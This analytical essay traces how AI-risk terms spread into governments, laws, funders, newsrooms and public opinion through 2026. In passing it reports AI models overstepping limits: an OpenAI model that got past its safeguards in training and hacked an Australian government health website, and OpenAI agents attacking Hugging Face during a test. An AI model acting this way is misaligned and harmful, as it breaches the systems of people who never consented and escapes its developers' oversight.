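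The American retreat also complicates the advice of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who feared that talk of existential risk would turn sceptics against safety work. Trump's officials objected most specifically to work on fairness and misinformation, which falls under the wide meaning of AI safety. Testing for biological weapons, a concern of the AI-risk community for years, survived. If the institutes had stuck to the narrow meaning from the start, they might have given Vance and Lutnick less to attack. But Vance's phrase about hand-wringing seems to cover worries about powerful AI too, so a narrower focus might have made little difference.

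### Where the word survived, and how it came back

American states have kept the word "safety" in their AI laws. New York's RAISE Act is short for Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, Illinois passed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, and California's SB 53 makes developers report "critical safety incidents". All three use the word mostly in the narrow sense of preventing large-scale deaths and damage. In Congress, by contrast, a 2026 draft bill from the House Science Committee would write the federal testing centre into law as the "Center for AI Security and Innovation".

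Companies also kept using the word. OpenAI's articles contained "safe" or "safety" 322 times between January and July 2025, only slightly below the 2024 rate, so the company didn't follow the British and US governments in retreating from it. By autumn 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI was also calling for "shared safety standards" and limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. It proposed that developers pass each capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards are good enough.

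OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, one that always gives it a quarter has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to fake if everyone uses the same hidden text. It does not measure danger, since a model that predicts text very well could be harmless or lethal. OpenAI suggests using it alongside other tests, and wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the model. The company also says it made "consequential safety decisions" without knowing whether its rivals had similar standards, and that pausing its own training in September had hurt it commercially. That gives it good reason to want rules that bind everyone, whether or not it worries about existential risk.

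The word "safety" returned to the White House in the accord of 29 September 2026. The six companies agreed to meet regularly and set standards "to improve the safety of their systems", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump also signed the accord, less than twenty months after his vice-president told an audience in Paris that he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. His administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies. According to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), the companies have accepted deadlines of the end of 2026 for internal teams and outside auditors, and 31 January 2027 for the first meeting of the independent oversight committee.

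In Britain the debate has moved from the institute's name to its powers. In October, as calls for regulation grew, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose. It is a research organisation inside a ministry, so it can test a model and publish the result, but it doesn't license anyone. It does have the government's attention. In September the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung, who had helped write the July 2023 paper on frontier AI, would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office published a letter from the institute's two directors to the prime minister, Andy Burnham.

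Ministers have started to use "safety" and "security" together. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as wanting Britain to lead the world "in AI safety and security". The combined name is probably the most accurate one available, because one incident can involve both. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, which was an accident for OpenAI and a break-in for the people who ran the website.

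## The people, money and publications that carried the words

Jade Leung's career shows several ways the community's words could reach officials. She worked at GovAI in its early years, moved to OpenAI, helped write the July 2023 paper that defined frontier AI by its danger, and then joined the British institute where she is now vice-chair. Few other cases are as easy to follow. Shared wording is the best evidence that a term spread from one group to another, followed by overlapping careers and then matching dates.

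### Government staff

The evidence is strongest in Britain, where the taskforce had advisers and partners from the community and published a definition that matched GovAI's word for word. An American case shows that hiring someone doesn't always bring in their vocabulary. In April 2024 the US AI Safety Institute made Paul Christiano, who had written one of the standard definitions of alignment, its head of AI safety. His new job was to test models for the government. VentureBeat had reported, citing unnamed sources, that some staff at the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign over his links with effective altruism. The institute had used "AI safety" in its wide sense from the beginning, and there is little sign that it narrowed the term after he arrived.

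The best-known investigation of staff in Congress is Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023. It described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays technology specialists' salaries while they work in government or at think tanks. A 1970 law allows this. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for Horizon's first fellows. The foundation, which also funded the project in which sceptics and worried specialists argued about p(doom), gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

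By the time of the article, more than a dozen fellows were working in Washington, some in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and others for congressional committees. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

Only dates and a job history suggest that this fellow was the source of Blumenthal's vocabulary. In May 2023 the senator took Altman's warning about human survival to be about jobs. By that September he and Josh Hawley wanted to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, and two years later they introduced a bill that defined "artificial superintelligence". But Blumenthal had also heard testimony from Amodei, Bengio and Russell in July 2023, and any of them could have explained the subject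 to him. His spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan, and said that the senator made his own decisions.

Other offices played down their fellows' roles. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI policy. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow had worked largely on a law about computer chips and scientific research. But photographs showed at least two Horizon fellows inside the first of Schumer's closed AI forums, in September 2023.

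Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the programme did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk or send them to particular offices. He said that Horizon was now independent of Open Philanthropy, but didn't answer when the reporter asked how much of its money still came from the foundation. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the foundation had never played an active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. According to a foundation document last updated in August 2022, the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but candidates did not have to hold any particular worldview.

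These statements can all be true, because a programme started by the effective altruism movement's main funder will attract people from the movement whether or not anybody screens applicants.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, argued that congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. Levine answered that neither the foundation nor its grantees were seeking financial gain. That may well be so, but it doesn't answer Stretton, since a foundation can want a particular law without profiting from it. Zwetsloot gave a better defence, which was that Congress lacks staff who understand technology and depends more on company lobbyists without them. Other groups also fund fellows, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

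Later accounts simplified the story. Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, although Horizon listed fellows and their placements on its own website. In 2025, Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* said Politico had found the fellows in "Senate Democratic offices", but some worked for Rounds and Young, who are Republicans.

None of this shows that a fellow taught a senator any of these terms. The closest evidence is an interview on *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast from the website Tech Policy Press, in which the host said that Schumer had gone round the room at one of the forums asking everyone for their p(doom) (Hendrix, 2024). If he did, the term had reached the Senate leadership. The forums were closed to the press, and Hendrix did not say who had told him. Schumer could have picked up the term from a guest,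 a fellow or a newspaper.

In May 2024 Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a plan for AI policy with a section called "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, took the section as a sign of the community's political relevance. All three of Schumer's co-authors had Horizon fellows, but the heading is ordinary English, and people outside the community also worried about AI's unintended consequences.

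### Open Philanthropy's money

The Horizon fellowship received only a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI. Politico's article gives these grants:

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Connection with the community's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | Made AGI its mission |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | 2019 and 2021 | $97 million | Its experts testified to Congress on existential risk |
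| Horizon | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | Placed fellows in government |
| Center for AI Safety | Late 2022 | $5.2 million | Organised the 2023 statement on extinction |
| RAND Corporation | April and May 2023 | $15.5 million | Its staff proposed licences for advanced AI |

Horizon's share of the total, about $150 million, is 2%. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism were spending $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, but he gave no source. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, published the same month as Politico's article, that several well-funded AI policy groups had recently appeared in the capital, most with links to the movement.

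RAND and the Georgetown centre both said donors did not control their conclusions. The Georgetown centre added that some of its researchers emphasised the harm AI already does. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies such harm, thought her side could not compete with the money and organisation of the effective altruists. Civil rights groups had held a Capitol Hill briefing of their own that September, which Senator Cory Booker attended.

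But money alone doesn't make a term popular. Open Philanthropy preferred the term "transformative AI" for very powerful AI, and Cotra used it in her forecasts. The foundation's publications and much of the research on existential risk used it for years. Yet *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, the EA Forum's guide to talking with officials, advised against it in 2023 because it sounded like jargon and experts disagreed about its meaning. Newspapers and legislatures have mostly ignored the term. "AGI", which the foundation didn't invent, spread much further.

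### Drafting

The July 2023 paper on frontier AI is the best-documented case of wording from the AI-risk community entering official language. Its 24 authors avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the EU's AI Act and other laws already used it for a wider class of systems.

On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of a network of policy groups that Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, had set up. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted privacy because the plan wasn't finished.

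Four weeks later Altman asked a Senate committee for a licensing system, and in September Blumenthal and Hawley proposed one. Alstott's plan and Altman's testimony could each have influenced the senators. To find out, someone would have to compare Alstott's text with the senators' proposal.

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had also helped prepare President Biden's executive order on AI, including the requirement that companies report on their most powerful models. RAND's part in the order is therefore much clearer than its part in the senators' plan, though the report doesn't show who chose the order's compute threshold.

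In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which means that they propose or formally back it and often help to write it, and the legislature's records name them. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was one of three sponsors of SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its sponsorship is strong evidence that the AI-risk community helped to write a bill with "frontier" in its title, although the term had been in government use for a year by then.

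### Companies

Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and now opposes it, argues that the AI companies grew out of the community. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains why Microsoft and Google invested billions, but not why anyone founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Torres says the founders believed that AGI would be the most important event in history and would lead to either utopia or extinction. Without these beliefs, Torres thinks, we would almost certainly not be talking about AGI.

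There is good evidence for the first part of this argument. Shane Legg proposed the name AGI and, soon after co-founding DeepMind, called AI his main worry for the century. In 2023 Altman publicly credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and helping DeepMind get funding. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the writings of "doomers" as Altman's inspiration for founding OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had close ties to Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, whose forecasts of AGI appeared on the foundation's website, sat on Anthropic's board, and the foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz had invested in the company and promised to give any profit to charity.

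Torres's claim that AGI would otherwise be off the agenda is much harder to test. Good and Gubrud both wrote about such machines without help from the movement. Companies would probably have built large language models anyway, because the models are useful, but they might not have announced that AGI was their goal. Torres also accepts that many employees reject the founders' beliefs or don't know about them.

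Companies have reasons to prefer some of these terms. "Frontier" implies that a company is ahead of its rivals. "AGI" and "superintelligence" suggest an enormous market to investors. "Safety" suggests that a firm is responsible, and "alignment" suggests a problem that its own engineers can solve. "p(doom)" doesn't help sales, and OpenAI's representative wouldn't give the New York City Council a number for the danger.

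It is harder to say whether rules for "frontier" models help the companies that build them. Levine argued that such rules would burden OpenAI and Anthropic while leaving start-ups with weaker models alone. Raji expected licences to favour the richest companies, because only they could afford them. The state laws that eventually passed are closer to Levine's description, since their heaviest duties fall on the largest developers, but they don't require licences and so don't test Raji's prediction. At the time, Altman supported licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it looked "like picking winners".

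The White House was soon using the companies' term "frontier". In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety promises to President Biden, and the document announcing them used the word. Five days later, four of the seven founded the Frontier Model Forum. The shared companies and close dates suggest that the word came from the companies, but officials could have taken it from the July paper, which had appeared two weeks before the promises.

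### A study of how the field grew

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied where many of these people came from. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, appeared in *First Monday* in 2024. Ahmed had first noticed the community as a graduate student at Berkeley, where its members attended AI events as a small, tightly knit group. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving large sums to causes that effective altruists favoured, and she wanted to see what effect the money would have.

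The researchers studied how the community forms and sustains itself by examining four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and competitions with cash prizes. They argue that these activities reinforce one another. A student might join a university club, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, take career advice from the forums, get a job at an AI company, and write research that the next student reads. The researchers call the result an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Its members bring its ideas with them when they take jobs in companies, universities and policy groups.

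Ahmed gave Hendrix two examples of how outsiders join in. Some computer science professors accepted grants from Bankman-Fried's fund so that they could teach less and do more research, without looking into the beliefs behind the money. Other people wore effective altruism merchandise and told Ahmed that they liked the community but not all its ideas. Ahmed and her colleagues also saw forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to the movement. This goes further than the EA Forum's advice about which words sound best to officials, because it hides who is speaking. Ahmed wants the kind of disclosure people expect when the tobacco industry pays for research.

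The paper explains well how a newcomer learns to talk about timelines and existential risk, but it is weaker on how the words reached everyone else. The researchers observe that existential risk had become a regular news topic and that policymakers had turned to the community for answers, but they don't trace any term into an article or a law.

They also left other groups, such as AI ethics scholars, for separate study. Without a comparison, it's hard to tell how unusual the community is, since many academic fields have reading lists, conferences, prizes and friendly donors. Ahmed also met people who wore the T-shirt but doubted the ideas, which somewhat weakens the picture of one coherent community.

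The paper's route to publication is also a reason for some caution. The editors of the special issue in which it appeared told Hendrix that reviewers elsewhere had found some of the submissions too negative or too general about the field. Contributors to the issue reviewed one another's papers instead. This may have allowed good work to be published that defensive reviewers would have rejected, but people who share a critical view of the industry are also less likely to notice one another's overstatements.

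The study nonetheless fills a gap in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of safety research, because Ahmed and her colleagues started with the forums.

### Funded journalism

In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed later worried that philanthropists were placing journalists who already held the community's views in major newsrooms, and that these journalists might be "laundering" its ideology. She also said that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of influential people in AI came from AI safety, which could make the community's views look like a consensus. However, *Time* was ranking influence rather than agreement, and the people who run AI companies are influential whatever they believe.

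The American news site Vox was early to write about AI risk for general readers. In 2018 it started Future Perfect, a section that drew on ideas from effective altruism and was supported by a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. That December, more than four years before most newspapers became interested, its reporter Kelsey Piper published a long explanation of why some researchers thought AI could wipe out humanity.

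Vox says that Future Perfect is editorially independent. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's family foundation gave the section a grant. After his company collapsed that November, Piper published private messages in which he insulted regulators and admitted that much of his talk about ethics was a front. The story, which a donor could hardly have wanted, is good evidence that donors did not control what Piper wrote about them, but it doesn't show whether their interests affected which subjects the section covered.

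The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which started in 2022, pays reporters to work in other organisations' newsrooms for several months and write about AI. It has supported reporting at Bloomberg, *Time*, The Verge and the *Los Angeles Times*. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Tarbell's backers, including Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the Future of Life Institute, a fund for effective altruism projects, and Cullen O'Keefe, one of the main writers of the July 2023 paper on frontier AI. Transformer, the publication that described Altman's inspiration, is also a Tarbell project.

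In 2025 OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about the arrangement, according to a Semafor account quoted in Roush (2025), *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics*. A Tarbell fellow had written a story for NBC about OpenAI that mentioned the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell. Readers ought to know about that connection. But OpenAI was complaining about coverage of itself, and AI companies pay news organisations too. In 2024 OpenAI signed a licensing deal with Vox Media, which publishes Vox and The Verge.

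Tarbell says it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write. Stephen Downes, a Canadian education writer, replied that it had already exercised influence by choosing the fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* made a related argument about the host newsrooms, which check a fellow's facts as they would anyone else's but pay little or nothing for the fellow. NBC News took on its Tarbell fellow in September 2025 and announced major layoffs the following month.

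Downes is right about selection, which a firewall can't remove. A reporter who has spent months studying AI risk will find it easier to write about alignment than about, for example, the working conditions of the people who label training data. Newsrooms also face commercial pressure. Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) points out that chatbots and search engines now answer readers' questions without sending them to news sites. So the technology these reporters cover is also making newsrooms more dependent on grants.

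Even so, Tarbell can't explain how the vocabulary first reached the newspapers. P(doom), existential risk and frontier AI all became common in the news in 2023, and Tarbell had only seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The evidence here consists of shared donors and people. A useful test would compare how often, and in which senses, fellows and their colleagues at the same outlet use the community's terms.

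### Essays, podcasts and a book

Kevin Roose, who explained p(doom) to readers of the *New York Times*, was on the paper's staff. Other outlets gave members of the community space to speak for themselves. On 29 March 2023 *Time* published an essay in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. At a White House briefing the next day, Fox News reporter Peter Doocy quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and some people in the room laughed. The prediction had reached a government briefing within a day, but it was worded in plain English.

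Podcasts gave specialists more time to define terms such as alignment and AGI, and let listeners hear how insiders use them. Yudkowsky spoke for over three hours on Lex Fridman's show the day after the *Time* essay appeared, and 80,000 Hours, the effective altruism movement's career-advice organisation, has run an interview series since 2017. Terms are difficult to trace from podcasts to a newspaper or a law, because people rarely cite a podcast as the place they learned a word.

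Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. The title states the danger without the community's jargon. The American subtitle refers to "superhuman AI" and the British one to "superintelligent AI". A year later Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which is close to what the book recommends, but the only link between the two is that one followed the other. The evidence of influence is firmer for another of the community's texts, because Sanders's earlier draft bill on data centres quoted the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence.

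## What the adoption shows about the community's influence

Donations, careers and shared phrases show that the AI-risk community was in a position to influence officials, but not how much it changed what they did. An official can adopt a word and ignore the policy that the people who coined it wanted. The best evidence comes from cases where we can compare the words officials adopted with the rules that followed.

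### Three explanations

One explanation is that officials and editors adopted the community's words because it had convinced them that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. If so, governments are likely to adopt its policies too, even when companies object and nothing has gone badly wrong yet.

Another explanation is that AI companies spread the words because talk of powerful and dangerous systems attracted investors and made the companies look responsible. If so, governments would likely use the vocabulary freely but adopt only measures that the companies find convenient, such as voluntary promises.

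The third explanation is that AI systems started doing things that the words described, and people with no link to the community needed names for them. If so, words and measures should appear soon after incidents and address what happened.

These explanations are compatible, since an incident may give legislators a reason to act while a draft written by someone else determines what they do. The companies know this. The day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the "AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it," according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times.

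### Two Californian bills

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. Both bills were about catastrophes caused by "frontier" models and used the same compute threshold, but they had different requirements.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one before training, and be able to shut the model down completely | Publish one and follow it |
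| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

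For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $20 million for a first offence, while SB 53 would allow up to $1 million.

SB 1047 is the best evidence that the community persuaded legislators to accept its concerns as well as its vocabulary. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, Hinton and Bengio supported it, and the legislature passed it over the objections of OpenAI, Google and Meta, even though no AI system had yet caused anything like the harm it described.

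Newsom then vetoed the bill. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to the largest models' basic functions. The first objection can't explain why he later signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. The second explains it better, because SB 53 is much less strict.

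SB 53's vocabulary was, if anything, closer to the community's than SB 1047's. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm", while SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk" and lists a model evading its developer's control among the dangers. A law with more of the community's vocabulary and less of its policy is what one would expect if company interests shaped the outcome, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. But several industry associations opposed even this lighter bill, so it was a compromise the companies could accept, not simply the law they wanted.

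New York has since adopted the 72-hour deadline that Newsom rejected, and Illinois has adopted the annual audit, which he also rejected. Illinois enacted its law on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have prompted it. Persuasion seems the most likely explanation for Illinois, though legislators there may just have wanted to improve on California's law. In November 2026, Wiener won a seat in Congress, succeeding Nancy Pelosi, who had publicly opposed SB 1047.

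### Congress after the alarm

The first federal response to the Hugging Face attack came on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, when Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, asked in August for language on containing AI systems in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

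These dates fit the events explanation, but the text of the Kill Switch Act fits it less well. The bill excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so the bill probably wouldn't have applied to the attack that came just before it. The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, thresholds similar to those in SB 1047 and SB 53. The bill's timing seems to have been a response to the attack, while much of its content came from earlier proposals.

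Coxon's warning in September moved many more politicians than the attack had. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days, but that their leaders showed little urgency. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the election. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) counted three Senate proposals, none with a timetable for a vote.

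Persuasion clearly played a part that month. On 16 September Bernie Sanders arranged for senators to hear from Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who once forecast transformative AI for Open Philanthropy and had since investigated the Hugging Face attack. Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from the leading AI companies was on the list of speakers.

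It is much harder to say whether the warning would have worked without the attack. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and gave reporters a far higher estimate of the danger than Evan Hubinger's 10%, and some senators responded with letters. The stronger reaction in 2026 suggests the summer's incidents made the warning believable. But AI had also become more capable and better known by then, and an election was eight weeks away, so the comparison can't isolate the attack's effect.

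The Democrats won that election, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A month later Congress had still not passed a law to regulate AI models, and the measures it had come closest to passing were on other subjects.

| Measure | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require a way to shut down the most powerful systems | In a House committee |
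| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports; allow emergency orders against a model | Its Democratic author is rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Introduced in September, not passed |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Change federal permits; protect customers from the energy costs of data centres | The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it |
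| Three bills on chip exports | Restrict sales to China of AI chips and the machines that make them | Leaders agreed to add them to the annual defence bill |

The Senate vote and the contents of the model bills come from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The chip bills respond to rivalry with China. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that they had been in preparation for months and that Nvidia's lobbying had removed a similar measure from the previous year's defence bill. An event in 2026 helped the new bills overcome the company's opposition. Many people in the AI-risk community also favour export controls, but there is no need to credit them with this result.

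Company interest is easiest to see in the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would have stopped states from placing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, now wants to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted her changes when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described them. If the law passes with the original clause, Congress will have adopted the community's word "frontier" in a statute that blocks stricter state rules. Passing Trahan's version would be better evidence that the community persuaded lawmakers. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

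### Senators who called it fearmongering

Some politicians rejected the language of catastrophe. In early October 2026, after Bill Gates said that AI could lead to "a billion deaths", the Republican senator John Cornyn called him "incredibly irresponsible" and accused him of "fearmongering". In Fox News' *GOP senators skeptical of Bill Gates’ ‘fearmongering’ AI warning* (2026), Cornyn also worried about regulatory capture, where rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. He thought a frightened public would demand regulation that let a few large companies shut out smaller rivals.

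Cornyn's objection resembles the one that critics on the left made about the Bletchley summit, though those critics drew a different conclusion. It has some force against licences but less against the Kill Switch Act, because a small company wouldn't reach the Act's threshold of $500 million in earnings. Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, answered that Gates's figure was less dire than the 10% chance of extinction that some people in the industry had mentioned.

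Others doubted the people giving the warnings. Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that give money to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI policies, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". But Cruz evidently thought he could suspect the people who warned of a catastrophe and still prepare for one. In the same week, he told a television audience "This is scary stuff" and said he hoped to make progress on Senator Amy Klobuchar's bill about nuclear and biological threats.

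The doubters included Republicans and at least one senior Democrat on a House committee, who told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make "extreme predictions" to the lawmaker usually damage their own credibility. The EA Forum's 2023 guide to talking with officials was meant to prevent this loss of credibility.

### What the public worried about

Public concern did not grow at first as the community's words became common, though it should have if the words had spread the community's fears. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% when YouGov repeated the question that November, soon after the Bletchley summit. MarketingProfs reported a figure of 36% from a poll of 1,110 adults that began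 on 27 November 2024.

That last poll began six days after the launch of the international network of AI safety institutes, when official use of "AI safety" was at its height. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance can't easily explain a ten-point fall. Gallup (2026) found a similar pattern with a different question. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

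Events explain part of this. The April 2023 poll came three weeks after the release of GPT-4 and within days of Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*, and concern declined as the shock wore off. But according to a later YouGov survey, concern had started to rise again in 2025, a year before the Hugging Face attack.

Since 2023, concern about AI ending humanity has risen mostly among people on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Both groups could read the same news about rogue agents, but by then a Republican president was promoting AI and Sanders was leading the campaign against it, so party loyalty may explain the difference. Concern about AI had once been unusually bipartisan. In August 2023,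 WIOD's *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* reported a poll in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race.

The August 2023 percentages are about 30 points higher than the shares who said they were concerned in April and November. People can agree that something could happen someday without worrying about it. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, since a person may be concerned because extinction seems likely or because it would be terrible. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September 2026 that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". The word "potentially" makes agreement easier, so comparing this figure with YouGov's 36% does not show that fear has doubled.

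Quinnipiac also found that 52% of people were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting by themselves. So the community's oldest fear came second even after a summer in which AI agents went rogue. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, but Quinnipiac had found nearly the same in March, before the attack and Coxon. The share of Americans who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose only from 36% to 39% between August and September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

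Voters' priorities may have changed more than their beliefs about AI. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In a November exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. However, the exit poll combined the two, and people may object to data centres because of their electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which have no obvious connection with human extinction.

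The public wanted one of the community's policies before the attack that led to a bill. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that in June 2026, a month before the attack, 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but a majority that large would probably remain if the questions were worded differently.

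### Did the language serve an ideology?

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in *First Monday* in 2024 that one family of ideas lies behind both the race to build AGI and the warnings about it. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, which also aimed to produce a superior kind of human. They argue that people who expect AGI to bring either utopia or extinction treat a hypothetical machine as the most important subject in the world, while companies build systems so general that they have no clear purpose and so can't be tested properly. Gebru and Torres prefer narrow systems with a defined purpose.

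Their history is partly right, because Bostrom and Sandberg came from the Extropians. They are also right about testing, since governments have repeatedly written about AGI and alignment without being able to test for either. But a belief can be true even if it came from a disreputable movement. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh complained in a 2023 essay that the label treated varied movements, some of them left-wing, as a conspiracy. Inherited ideology also poorly explains the fears of Hinton and Bengio, who spent decades building neural networks before they began to warn about them.

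The label also hides an important disagreement. Marc Andreessen and MIRI both write about transformative AI, but he opposes nearly all regulation and MIRI wants an international halt. A theory that groups them together can't predict which of them a government will follow.

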